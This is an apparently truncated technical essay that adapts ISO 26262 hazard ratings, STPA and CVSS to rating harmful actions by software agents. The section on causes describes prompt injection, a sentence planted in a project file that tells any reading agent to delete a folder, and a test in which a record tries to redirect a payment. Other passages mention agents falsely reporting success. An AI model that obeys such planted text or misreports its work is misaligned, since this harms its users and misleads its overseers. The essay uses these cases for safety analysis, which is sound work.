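# Adapting ISO 26262 severity, exposure and controllability ratings to software agent actions

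## How ISO 26262 rates a hazardous event

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, which concerns what happens when a vehicle's electronics or software malfunction, such as when an airbag fires on an empty road or the headlights go out on a dark bend. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in 2011, adapting the more general standard IEC 61508. The second edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (December 2018), is still current, although ISO's catalogue marks it for revision. Part 3 describes hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), a procedure engineers use to judge how dangerous each possible malfunction would be before the vehicle is built. They rate how badly the malfunction could injure people, how often the vehicle is in a situation where that could happen, and how likely the driver or a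 bystander is to avert the harm. Together, the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how rigorous the safety work must be.

A software agent is an AI system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task by calling tools. A tool call is a request that the model writes in a fixed format, for example to run a script, change a database record or send an email. An ordinary program then carries it out. The effects a call can have depend on the agent's permissions, which are the accounts, keys and access rights its operator has given it. A command to delete old files is harmless in a scratch folder, but the same command can destroy a company's backups if the agent holds an administrator's key to them. ISO 26262 was not written for such systems, but anyone who deploys one must, like a car engineer, decide which of many possible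 failures deserve the most care, even though most of them haven't happened yet.

### From the item to the hazardous event

The analysis begins with an item, which is a function of the whole vehicle together with the systems that carry it out. Steering is an item, and so is adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, explains that the definition covers the item's normal behaviour, its limits and its interactions with its surroundings, and leaves hardware and code for later. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) notes that the item also marks where ISO 26262 applies. Separating a car's many items from one another is laborious, and according to a consultancy's guide, Kugler Maag's *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment acc.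 to ISO 26262:2018*, it is hard enough that the job falls to the car manufacturer, who has to know how they all relate.

Analysts rate the item as if it had no internal safety mechanisms, a rule that *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) takes from Part 3. If a cruise control includes a check that discards implausible radar readings, for example, analysts ignore the check in the rating, because the resulting level will determine how dependable the check has to be. They may consider a measure outside the item when they judge controllability, but only if no common failure could disable both the measure and the item.

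Engineers next list the possible malfunctions. A malfunction is a failure, or any unintended behaviour, measured against the design intent. Engineers find candidates by brainstorming, by consulting checklists and quality records, or by using failure mode and effects analysis, which examines how each function could fail and what would follow. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a study for the US road safety regulator, objects that brainstorming and checklists depend on the participants' experience and memory, which are a poor basis for assessing new technology. Kugler Maag's guide adds reasonably foreseeable misuse by the driver to the list. The list excludes harm from a system that works exactly as its designers intended. ISO leaves such "nominal performance" out of the scope of ISO 26262 and covers it in a companion standard,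 ISO 21448.

Analysts rate hazardous events rather than malfunctions alone. A hazardous event is the hazard a malfunction causes, paired with an operational situation, meaning a scenario that can occur during the vehicle's life. *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* (Becker, Nasser and Brewer, 2020) applies the 2018 edition to driver assistance in city buses and shows how much the situation can affect the rating. It rates excessive propulsion, where the bus accelerates harder than it should, at ASIL C for adaptive cruise control, because the bus could hit a pedestrian or cyclist at over 30 miles an hour. It rates the same hazard at ASIL A for automated parking, because speeds in the bus yard are lower, so the likely injuries are milder and the driver has longer to react.

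The situations need enough detail for a rating but not too much. Becker and colleagues described theirs using 13 categories, including speed, traffic, road geometry, weather and whether passengers were standing. Combining all of these (a wet, steep, sharply curved street at night with heavy traffic and a standing crowd on board) makes the situation so rare that its exposure rating drops sharply, which also lowers the level. ISO 26262 therefore calls for situations broad enough to prevent this. There is no fixed test for how broad they must be.

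### The classes and their thresholds

The main text of Part 3 describes the classes in words. The numbers are in Annex B, which ISO labels informative, so they are guidance and not requirements.

| Class | Wording | Informative threshold, 2018 edition |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | No injuries | Under 10% probability of any injury (AIS 1–6) |
| S1 | Light and moderate injuries | Over 10% probability of AIS 1–6, but short of S2 |
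| S2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Over 10% probability of AIS 3–6, but short of S3 |
| S3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, fatal injuries | Over 10% probability of AIS 5–6 |
| E0 | Incredible | No figure |
| E1 | Very low probability | By duration: no figure. By frequency: less than once a year for the great majority of drivers |
| E2 | Low probability | Under 1% of operating time, or a few times a year for the great majority of drivers |
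| E3 | Medium probability | 1% to 10% of operating time, or once a month or more for an average driver |
| E4 | High probability | Over 10% of operating time, or almost every drive |
| C0 | Controllable in general | No figure |
| C1 | Simply controllable | Over 99% of average drivers or other road users can avoid harm |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% can |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Under 90% can |

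AIS stands for the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which rates injuries from 1 (minor) through 3 (serious) and 5 (critical) to 6 (untreatable). The severity classes also depend on probability. An event is rated S3 once the chance of a critical or worse injury exceeds one in ten, even if most people would not be badly hurt. For collisions, engineers can estimate that chance from crash statistics. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes the usual approach, the Delta-V method, which estimates a range of injuries from the type of collision and the sudden change in a vehicle's velocity.

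Exposure is rated by duration or by frequency, depending on how a malfunction leads to harm. Headlights that fail at night create immediate danger, so their rating depends on the share of driving time the car spends in the dark. A dead airbag causes no harm until a crash, so its rating depends on how often crashes happen. Kugler Maag's guide gives 400 hours as a common assumption for a passenger car's yearly operating time, which puts E3 between 4 and 40 hours a year. Both measures cover only how long or how often the vehicle is in a situation where a failure would matter, not how often the item fails.

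Each step up in exposure is meant to represent roughly a tenfold increase. (Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, a widely available explainer of the 2011 edition, gives the correct band for E3 but later mistakenly assigns the same band to E2.) The German car industry association has compiled a catalogue of driving situations with suggested exposure classes, but the right class still varies with the vehicle and the place. Electronic Design gives the example of black ice on a bridge, which is rarer in Florida than in Manitoba. Becker and colleagues found a harder case in railway crossings. An average driver seldom meets one, but a bus whose route runs over one meets it on every trip. They found no guidance in the standard for such an outlier, so they used national average frequencies.

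Part 1, the standard's vocabulary, defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved", possibly with outside help. The person is usually the driver but can be a passenger, or a pedestrian who jumps clear. In the bus study, severity and exposure came out higher than for cars because buses carry standing passengers and drive among crowds. But a professional driver can justify a rating of C2 where an ordinary motorist would get C3, so the final levels ended up close to those for cars.

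Van Eikema Hommes argues that determining whether 90% of drivers could avoid harm requires human-factors trials with a valid sample, run on the actual warning lights and pedals, and those details seldom exist when the rating is due. According to Electronic Design, the 2011 edition said that 90% of drivers were "usually" able to avoid harm, but did not specify which drivers or how often. C3 is also a very wide class, since it includes both an event that 85% of drivers would survive unharmed and one in which no driver could do anything to avoid harm.

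### Reading off the level

With three classes in hand, analysts look up the level in a table.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
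| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

QM stands for quality management: the manufacturer's ordinary quality processes suffice, and ISO 26262 adds nothing. Nobody needs to memorise the table, because Schildbach gives a shortcut that reproduces it. Add the three class numbers. A sum of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM. If any of the three classes is zero, the event gets no ASIL whatever the other two are. (Whether anyone ought to add up class numbers that only express a ranking is a question for later.)

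Of the 36 combinations in the table, 18 are rated QM, eight A, six B, three C and one D. An event is rated D only if it is potentially fatal, common and hard to control. Lowering any single rating by one class lowers the level by one step, so a one-class disagreement about exposure affects the result as much as a one-class disagreement about severity.

### Unintended braking on a motorway

In one example, the item is a car's automatic emergency braking function, which brakes by itself when it detects an obstacle. The malfunction is full braking with nothing in the way, and the situation is motorway traffic with another car close behind.

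To estimate severity roughly, suppose that two cars travel at 130 km/h, one second (36 metres) apart. The first car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The driver behind takes a second and a half to react, then brakes equally hard. The second car hits the first less than four seconds after the first began braking, travelling about 43 km/h faster than it. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for language models that perform this kind of analysis, includes for comparison a simple rule that rates any speed difference of 30 km/h or more as S3. The rule is crude, and its ASILs matched the benchmark's reference ratings poorly (a macro-F1 score of 0.171, where 1 would be perfect). It uses the speed difference, but in a rear-end collision between two cars of equal weight, each car's velocity changes by only about half that, here some 22 km/h, so an analyst with Delta-V tables might argue for S2. If the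 vehicle behind is a lorry, S3 is easy to defend.

Exposure could be rated E4 or E3. Most cars spend well over a tenth of their operating time on fast roads, which supports E4, and *SAFARI* likewise starts highway scenarios at that rating. But the situation also included a car close behind, and someone could reasonably argue that the two coincide less than 10% of the time, which would make it E3.

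The remaining rating is controllability. The driver of the braking car has almost no time to notice the error and override it, so avoiding a crash depends on the driver behind. At a one-second gap, it seems likely that fewer than 90% of such drivers would avoid the crash, which would make the class C3.

S3, E4 and C3 add up to 10, which is ASIL D. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists some types of unwanted braking among its typical examples of D. However, Becker and colleagues report that the American guideline SAE J2980 puts excessive braking in passenger cars at B to C. Lowering controllability one step to C2 gives a sum of 9, which is C, and also lowering exposure one step to E3 gives 8, which is B. All three levels seem defensible, and they have quite different costs for the manufacturer. When analysts have rated the same hazard in several situations, the worst one determines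 the level.

The analysis ends with a safety goal for each event that has an ASIL. Here the goal might be to prevent full braking when there is no obstacle. A safety goal describes what must not happen and leaves the technical means open. If one goal covers several hazardous events, it takes the highest ASIL among them. Each requirement that engineers later derive from a goal inherits its ASIL. A review team then checks the analysis, and somebody outside the development team has to confirm it. According to Kugler Maag's guide, the independent check is there to prevent misinterpretation and cheating.

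### What the level is for

An ASIL is closer to a description of the work a part requires than to a measure of how risky the part is. ISO uses the levels to specify which of the standard's requirements apply, and higher levels bring more demanding methods of design, analysis and testing. Hardware also has numerical targets, which Schildbach gives as 10 dangerous failures per billion hours of operation for ASIL D and 100 for ASILs B and C. Software does not wear out or fail at random, so its ASIL mostly governs the development process.

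The ratings leave out how likely the item is to malfunction. This can look like an oversight, since ISO 26262 defines risk in the usual way, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Annex B explains the omission with a small formula:

$$R = F(f, C, S), \qquad f = E \times \lambda$$

Risk $R$ is a function of the hazardous event's frequency ($f$), controllability and severity. Frequency depends on exposure and on $\lambda$, the failure rate of the item. Analysts estimate severity ($S$), exposure ($E$) and controllability ($C$) but leave out $\lambda$, because at this stage the item exists only as a description and has no failure rate. The ASIL then determines how much engineers must do to keep $\lambda$ low. *Risk Management Core* (2023) describes risk in ISO 26262 as implicit because it appears as a set of obligations and never as a number.

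Other industries rate hazards differently. For hardware, the US military standard MIL-STD-882E combines severity with the probability of the mishap itself, while DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, uses severity alone. Van Eikema Hommes leans towards the aviation approach and illustrates a problem with the automotive one. A driver leaves the motorway on a tightly curved exit ramp with adaptive cruise control switched on. The forward radar does not reach far enough round the bend, and the car hits the one ahead. The collision is rated S3, but the standard's own examples put leaving a motorway by a ramp at only E2, and the annex puts the unavailability of a driver assistance system at C0 or C1. The sum is at most 6, so the standard requires only ordinary quality management for a potentially fatal collision. She found no evidence for the assumption that drivers would take over so easily,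 and concludes that where data are missing it is conservative to use severity alone.

Her criticism of the evidence seems right, but the remedy creates an equally real problem. Nearly every fault in steering or braking can kill someone, so nearly everything would be rated at the top of the scale, and the scale would no longer help anyone decide where to focus effort. She also concedes that another situation might raise the cruise control hazard above QM, since the worst case determines the rating.

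A second omission, which gets less attention, is that ISO 26262 has no explicit requirement to add up risk across hazards, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) observes. Engineers reduce each hazard to an acceptable level separately, without having to assess the combined risk of a few hundred such hazards in one vehicle.

### What the scales take for granted

The thresholds work as well as they do because cars are alike in ways that the standard rarely needs to mention. Software agents differ from one another in these ways, so the assumptions are worth stating.

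Harm in ISO 26262 means physical injury or damage to health. It excludes damage to property, including the car itself, as well as financial and reputational losses. Under a literal reading, an agent's erasure of a firm's customer records would be rated S0 unless someone's health depended on them. The analysis would stop there, because a zero rating for severity, exposure or controllability rules out an ASIL.

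The people at risk are in or near the vehicle. The severity scale has no class above S3, so an event that could kill one person gets the same rating as one that could kill forty. This is tolerable for road vehicles because physics limits how many people one vehicle can hit. An agent's reach, meaning all the systems, data and people its action can affect, has no comparable limit. It depends on the agent's permissions and on who receives the output.

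In a hazardous driving event, time is short, and everyone involved knows at once that something is wrong. In the motorway example, less than four seconds passed between the first braking and the crash. "Timely reactions" has a fairly clear meaning on that scale, but a much less clear one for a wrong database entry, which may do no harm for a month and which someone may or may not notice in the meantime.

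Controllability ratings also assume an average driver who is awake, fit to drive, licensed and at the wheel. Populations of drivers are large and reasonably well studied, so a figure like 90% is meaningful even where nobody has measured it. This assumption is already weaker for automated vehicles, whose occupants may not be watching the road. An agent's operator may be an expert who reads every command, or may not be present at all.

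Finally, when rating exposure, analysts must ignore how many vehicles carry the item. A braking system fitted to two million cars gets the same class as one fitted to two hundred cars, because the scale describes the situations that one vehicle and its driver meet. The equivalent for an agent would be to rate one copy in one deployment, even where an operator runs ten thousand copies of the same model with the same permissions and an update can give them all the same fault at once.

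## Choosing the event to rate: action, permissions and situation

A list of an agent's tools is not enough to rate severity, because the harm a tool can do depends on the situation in which the agent uses it. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to Nancy Leveson's systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), gives the example of the brake command from an airliner's automatic braking unit. The unit is meant to brake after touchdown, but braking during a normal takeoff can send the aircraft off the runway, so nobody can assess the command without its context. The handbook adds that engineers would never have included a command that was always unsafe.

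Email works the same way. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send messages. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and, in telling the colleagues, discloses the appointment. The colleagues did need to hear about the new time, and the harm comes entirely from combining that content with those recipients. One option the paper offers is to ask for confirmation before external emails and skip it for internal ones. That rule alone would have let this message through. (A stricter rule in the same paper, that no email may contain details private to others, would have stopped it.)

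The effect of a deletion command depends on network position as well as permissions. A command to delete a database does nothing if the machine running it can't reach the database over the network. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) were warier of deletion than of most requests, and they considered whether the action made sense in context and how easily they could reverse it. Some based their limit on how far the agent could reach.

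### The rated unit

The event to rate is therefore a wrong action, taken with particular permissions, in a situation where it can do harm. Leveson and Thomas describe an unsafe control action in five parts: the controller, how the command is wrong, the command itself, the context, and the hazard it leads to. For a software agent, the description needs a few more fields because permissions and reach differ between deployments. Suppose a designer asks a coding assistant to delete some temporary files.

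| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and deployment | One copy of a coding assistant on a designer's laptop |
| Task | Delete the temporary files from last week's build |
| Wrong action | Deletes the whole project folder, not the temporary folder inside it |
| Permissions | The designer's own account, which can write to the team's shared drive |
| Situation | The project folder is on the shared drive, eight people are working in it, and the last backup ran overnight |
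| Reach | The drive, the eight people, and a program that builds the customer's test version from the folder each night |
| Consequence | The team loses up to a day's work and the customer's test version is late |
| People who could intervene | The designer and the drive's administrator |
| Measures outside the agent | The nightly backup, under an account the agent cannot use |

Changing one entry can change the result. The mistake wastes a few minutes if the folder is a private copy, but the team could lose years of work if the designer's account can also delete the backups.

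Leveson and Thomas warn against two mistakes in describing the context. One is writing the outcome ("deletes files, causing data loss"), which leaves no condition to rate or prevent. The other is writing the cause ("deletes the folder because it believes the folder is temporary"). The situation field should describe the actual state of the drive, regardless of what the agent has inferred about it.

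When rating an event, analysts ignore a confirmation prompt built into the assistant, just as they ignore the cruise control's check on its radar readings. Similarly, in STPA, a worst-case method, analysts keep an unsafe action on the list even when a safeguard is in place.

### Finding the wrong actions

Analysts can generate candidates with guide words, which are short prompts they apply to each action. The technique comes from HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), developed in the chemical industry. STPA has four types of unsafe control action: the controller fails to give a needed command, gives one that causes a hazard, gives a command at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues one for too long or too short a time. Leveson and Thomas maintain that these are provably complete, with wrong amounts and directions as subcategories. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*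 (2025) used a six-item version on a system in which language models call other programs. One item is "incorrect", which is worth splitting into "wrong target" and "too much" for a software agent because permissions strongly affect both. The calendar agent's notification email could then go wrong as follows.

| Guide word | Wrong action | Situation that makes it harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Not done | Moves the meeting and tells nobody | A client is already travelling to it |
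| Done when not wanted | Announces a change the user was only considering | Attendees rebook their flights |
| Wrong target | Writes to someone with the same name at another firm | The message mentions an unannounced merger |
| Too much | Includes the reason for the change | The reason is medical |
| Wrong order | Announces the new time before the calendar accepts it | The calendar rejects the change |
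| Too long | Keeps sending reminders after the conflict is over | The list has 4,000 addresses |

"Not done" is an omission, so there is no tool call to inspect, but it still belongs in the analysis. An agent that avoided every leak by never sending email would leave attendees waiting in the wrong place, so Doshi and colleagues require a prompt notice after each change. "Too long" applies only to actions with a duration, such as a repeating loop or a background job, and not to most tool calls.

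Full STPA begins earlier, with the losses to avoid. Doshi and colleagues derive these by asking what each affected person values and taking the opposite, so for someone who values privacy, the loss is a leak of private information. Analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what feedback they receive, before they list unsafe actions and look for their causes. The diagram helps analysts find hazards that a single tool would not suggest. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that itself performs safety analyses, and one hazard it finds is that a report is emailed while validation errors are unresolved. An analyst looking only at the email function would have little reason to consider this.

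Some wrong actions are messages to the user. A false report of success changes no file, but a person who believes the backup is complete may delete the originals. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) grades every test run for attempts to write to an app the user had not authorised and for irreversible effects outside the task. It also checks whether the agent claims success on unfinished work or stops without reporting back. The 14 failure modes in *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which include inaction and failure to validate a tool's output, are a useful second check after the guide words.

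It is less clear whether people or language models should do the searching. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* found language models effective at working through a checklist. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives decision-makers a 90-minute guide-word exercise to do without automated help. That exercise tests the decision-makers' own understanding, so both approaches can be used if the people search before the model does.

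### Why the list has no probabilities

None of these entries includes the likelihood that the agent will make the mistake, and Leveson would leave it out too. She and Thomas explain that a probability of failure assumes failures are statistically random, which software failures are not. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), Leveson calls software "pure design". A redundant copy has the same flaw as the original. She writes that almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, often because something is missing from them. A missing requirement has no failure rate to look up. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* cites a study of 387 errors that engineers found while testing software for the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The potentially hazardous errors came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and the necessary ones, and from misunderstandings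 about how the software connected to the rest of the system.

Ladkin (2005) describes a different obstacle, a mathematical limit on testing that two pairs of researchers published in 1993. If failures occur at a constant rate, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours takes about three million hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years. The failure rate may well exist in this case, but nobody can demonstrate that it is low enough.

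Leveson's argument applies less well to language models than to an autopilot. Most agents generate text with some randomness, so the same request can produce the right command 99 times and the wrong one once, and a tester can measure the error rate. However, that rate holds only for the model version and requests tested. Her point about requirements still applies, since a calendar agent with no rule about medical privacy may leak medical details whenever the situation arises.

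The dispute matters little for the rating itself, since ISO 26262 leaves out the failure rate. Leveson objects mainly to the next step, because she sees no scientific basis for assigning levels of rigour to software development, which is largely what an ASIL does for software. She would replace likelihood with the strength of the available controls, ranked from eliminating a cause by design down to relying on training and procedures.

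### Fault, insufficiency or attack

The automotive industry divides hazardous events by cause among several standards. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) assigns faults to ISO 26262 and attacks to ISO/SAE 21434, which rates financial, operational and privacy impacts as well as safety. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in a specification or limits on performance that cause hazardous behaviour under certain conditions even when nothing has broken. One of its examples closely resembles the motorway case: an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. A failed sensor or an intruder in the car's network could cause the same braking, and the driver behind would face the same collision.

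The deleted project folder could also have any of these causes. A bug might have cut a file path short, the model might have misjudged which folder was temporary, or an outsider might have planted a sentence in a project file telling any agent that reads it to clear the folder. Planting such a sentence is called prompt injection. It works only because the model does not reliably separate instructions from the text it is processing, so the event is both an attack and an insufficiency. In one test in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, the agent reads a record in which someone other than the user contradicts the user's instructions, for example to redirect a payment. In a real company, that record could come from a fraudster or from a colleague who made a mistake.

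Even for cars, the division between systematic faults and insufficiencies is partly a convention, and ISO concedes that one could interpret insufficiencies as systematic faults. The division is weaker still for a trained model, because nobody specified its behaviour line by line. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to a hazard.

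Sorting by cause too early can also hide a hazard. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analysed a hands-off driving feature that might switch on where it should not. They rated this QM under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible for the car. In a parallel ISO 21448 analysis, they rated it S2 and C2, enough to require a further assessment of the remaining risk, which a team that stopped at QM would have missed.

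Severity does not depend on the cause once the template states the action, the permissions and the situation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) mentions an agent with remote access to its user's machine that made unintended changes and left the computer unusable. An analyst could have rated the severity of that loss before knowing why it happened. Exposure and controllability are harder to separate from the cause, because an attacker can wait for the worst moment and hide the evidence. It makes sense to rate severity first, and to add a separate entry for an attack wherever deliberate timing or concealment would change the other two ratings.

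### Tracing reach

The reach field takes the most work to fill in. Analysts should start by listing every credential the agent can use, every system it can write to, every recipient it can message, and every program that acts on its output without a person checking. Listing only the tools named in the agent's instructions is not enough. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the surrounding environment also confers authority, through network routes, delegated tokens and services that will act on the agent's behalf. A warning in the prompt does not remove this authority. Analysts should also list everything the agent's account can read, since any of it may be disclosed in the agent's output.

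Authority also passes between people and agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) observes that an agent that cannot open a confidential file may still be able to approve someone else's access to it. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a healthcare governance professional describes a colleague with access to patient records who creates an agent and shares it, giving everyone who can use the agent a way to access the records.

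From this inventory, analysts follow the effects outward. If $R_0$ is everything the agent can affect directly, each further step adds whatever the previous set can affect:

$$R_{k+1} = R_k \cup \{x : \text{something in } R_k \text{ can affect } x\}$$

*SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security, describes methods that automate part of this by searching a graph of permissions for every resource an account can access. Such a graph leaves out people who act on what the agent produces, such as a clerk who pays an invoice because the agent's email looked right, so analysts have to add them by hand.

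### Where to stop

In a well-connected company the set soon includes almost everything, so analysts need a rule for where to stop. Suppose an agent at a medicines wholesaler enters a pack size of 100 tablets in a product table when the true size is 10. The wholesaler's stock program reports ten times as many tablets as the warehouse holds. A hospital's ordering program reads that figure and proposes postponing an order. A pharmacist approves the change, and two weeks later a ward runs out of the tablets.

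If analysts stop at the first organisational boundary, they record the typing error as an inventory error and leave out any harm to the hospital's patients. Stopping there is practical because the wholesaler can inspect its own systems but not the hospital's. (CVSS, the scoring system for software vulnerabilities, has its own limit on how far to follow an impact.) But it makes the severity rating depend on ownership. If the wholesaler also owned the hospital, analysts would trace the same error further and probably rate it as more severe.

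A fixed number of hops is easier to apply consistently if analysts agree on what counts as a hop. Two hops from the product table reach the hospital's ordering program but not the ward. If an engineer later puts a message queue between the two programs, two hops no longer reach the hospital, although the danger is unchanged.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) limits chains of delegation more carefully, by giving each agent a damage budget. An agent may use a resource $r$ only if it is within the agent's scope and

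$$\text{blast}(r) \le \beta_{\max} - \beta_{\text{consumed}}$$

where $\text{blast}(r)$ is a score from 0 to 1 for the damage that could come through $r$, $\beta_{\max}$ is the agent's ceiling and $\beta_{\text{consumed}}$ is what the chain has already used. Scope can only narrow and consumption can only grow down the chain, so a sub-agent never has more reach than the agent that delegated to it. This is a real guarantee about permissions, but it does not settle where consequences end. Someone has to give the product table its score in advance, and the right score depends on how far they followed the effects.

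*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* defines an agent's blast radius as what one mistake can reach before a new authorization decision is needed. Under that definition, the trace would end at the pharmacist. This is more sensible than counting hops, because a person could catch the error at a checkpoint. But in this example the pharmacist relies on the false figure and approves, so the error continues. It is therefore better to treat the checkpoint as evidence about controllability than as the end of the harm.

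The remaining option is to follow the effects to the reasonably foreseeable final outcome, which in this case is a patient without medicine. Automotive analysts already do this when they rate false braking, since they include injuries to the people behind the braking car. But "reasonably foreseeable" is vague. ISO 21448 applies the phrase to misuse, which gives little guidance on how long a chain of effects may be, and two analysts could disagree about whether a wholesaler should foresee a hospital ward running out of medicine. Leveson notes that when consequences are uncertain, assuming the worst case makes every event severe, while assuming the expected case may be too optimistic. The rule also misses recipients that nobody knows about.

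Even so, it is the only one of these rules that reliably extends the analysis to the patient, so it seems the best default. Analysts can leave less room for interpretation by writing down each link, the evidence that it exists, and whether anyone checks the data there. They can stop where the next link would require an independent mistake or an unusual coincidence. The pharmacist's approval is neither, because it follows from the figure on the screen.

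## What CVSS and its extension for AI agents measure and miss

Analysts can reuse parts of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and its extension for AI agents, AIVSS, but neither can replace ratings of severity, exposure and controllability. Security teams usually use CVSS to rate the severity of a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker can exploit, on a scale from 0 to 10. The current specification is *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), published by FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security incident response teams. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing AIVSS.

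### How CVSS 4.0 builds a score

FIRST sorts the metrics into four groups.

| Group | What it describes | Who supplies it | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | How an attacker could exploit the flaw, and the damage that would follow | Usually the vendor | Sets the starting score |
| Threat | Whether attacks or attack code already exist | The organisation using the software | Can lower it |
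| Environmental | Where the software sits in that organisation and how much depends on it | The organisation using the software | Can raise or lower it |
| Supplemental | Safety, ease of automation, recovery and other context | Usually the vendor, and optional | None |

The Base group has five metrics for how hard the attack is and six for impact. The impact metrics cover confidentiality (who can read the information), integrity (whether the information is trustworthy) and availability (whether the system works). Analysts rate each as High, Low or None, once for the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, and once for any other affected systems, called subsequent systems. A system here means computing logic with one coherent function and one set of security policies, so a smart speaker and a database that serves only that speaker count as one system.

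The Threat and Environmental metrics in CVSS default to the worst case if nobody fills them in, so a vendor's published score describes a reasonable worst case across all customers. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* warns that the base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* advises customers to add the local metrics to turn worst-case severity into an estimate of risk.

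The CVSS Base, Threat and Environmental metrics allow about 15 million combinations, too many for experts to rank. To derive scores, FIRST's working group sorted the combinations into 270 sets of roughly comparable severity, using three levels for ease of access, two for complexity, five for impact on the vulnerable system, three for impact on subsequent systems and three for the maturity of attack code (3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3). Experts compared sets with one another, and the group used Elo, the algorithm that ranks chess players by their results, to rank the sets from those judgments. A set gained points when an expert judged it more severe than the set it was compared with.

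The group then had to fit the ranking to the familiar bands: Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 to 10.0). Five of its thirty-odd members marked where they thought each boundary fell, and the group took the average. Within each band, a clustering algorithm gave the same score to sets with similar Elo points. A final adjustment separates combinations within a set:

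$$s(v) = s(M) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_i\,\frac{d_i}{D_i}$$

Here $s(M)$ is the score of the set's most severe combination. For each grouping criterion $i$, $\Delta_i$ is the gap to the next less severe set, $d_i$ is how many steps combination $v$ lies below the top of its set, and $D_i$ is the largest possible number of steps. The sum covers the $n$ criteria for which a less severe set exists.

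A CVSS score is therefore a position in an expert ranking, so an 8 doesn't mean twice as much harm as a 4. FIRST's method has one advantage over adding up class numbers, because the experts judged whole combinations of metrics, so nobody had to assume that a step in one metric counts as much as a step in another.

### What an agent analysis can borrow

The most useful part of CVSS is its separate rating for subsequent systems. ISO 26262 has no equivalent, because a car rarely passes its malfunction on to other machines. Suppose a flaw in the medicines wholesaler's product table let an outsider change pack sizes. An analyst could treat the table as the vulnerable system and the hospital's ordering program as a subsequent system, and rate the loss of integrity separately for each.

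CVSS can also represent injury. In the Environmental group, an organisation can set the integrity or availability impact on subsequent systems to Safety, the highest level, if an attack could predictably cause at least a major injury. FIRST takes its injury categories from IEC 61508, the standard that ISO 26262 adapts. Unlike the S0 to S3 scale, IEC 61508 separates one death from several, but CVSS merges major injury, one death and many deaths into a single value. The base score has no Safety value, so harm to a patient from the wrong pack size would affect the score only if the organisation using the software added the rating itself.

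Local adjustment corresponds to rating one deployment of an agent. FIRST gives the example of a service that runs with administrator rights by default, so an attacker who took it over could cause High impact of every kind. An organisation that runs the same service with fewer rights can lower each impact to Low. One that keeps the system on an isolated network could reduce the rating for how remotely an attacker can strike. Organisations can also record how much they depend on a system by rating the effects of its failure from limited to catastrophic.

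Three of the Supplemental metrics come close to properties that matter for agents, although none of them changes the score.

The Recovery metric has the values Automatic, User and Irrecoverable. It resembles reversibility but covers services, not data. If a calendar agent emails a medical detail to the wrong firm, the mail system needs no recovery, but the disclosure cannot be undone.

Value Density is a rough, two-level measure of reach. It distinguishes a target with few resources, such as one person's email program, from one with concentrated resources, such as a central mail server.

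The Automatable metric in CVSS records whether attackers can repeat the whole attack across many targets without manual work. A fault that affects ten thousand copies of an agent at once is a similar problem, but ISO 26262 deliberately leaves the number of vehicles out of its exposure rating.

FIRST lets each organisation decide how much weight to give these metrics. Two vulnerabilities can therefore both score 8.1 even if victims recover from one within a minute and never recover from the other.

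### A mistake may involve no vulnerability

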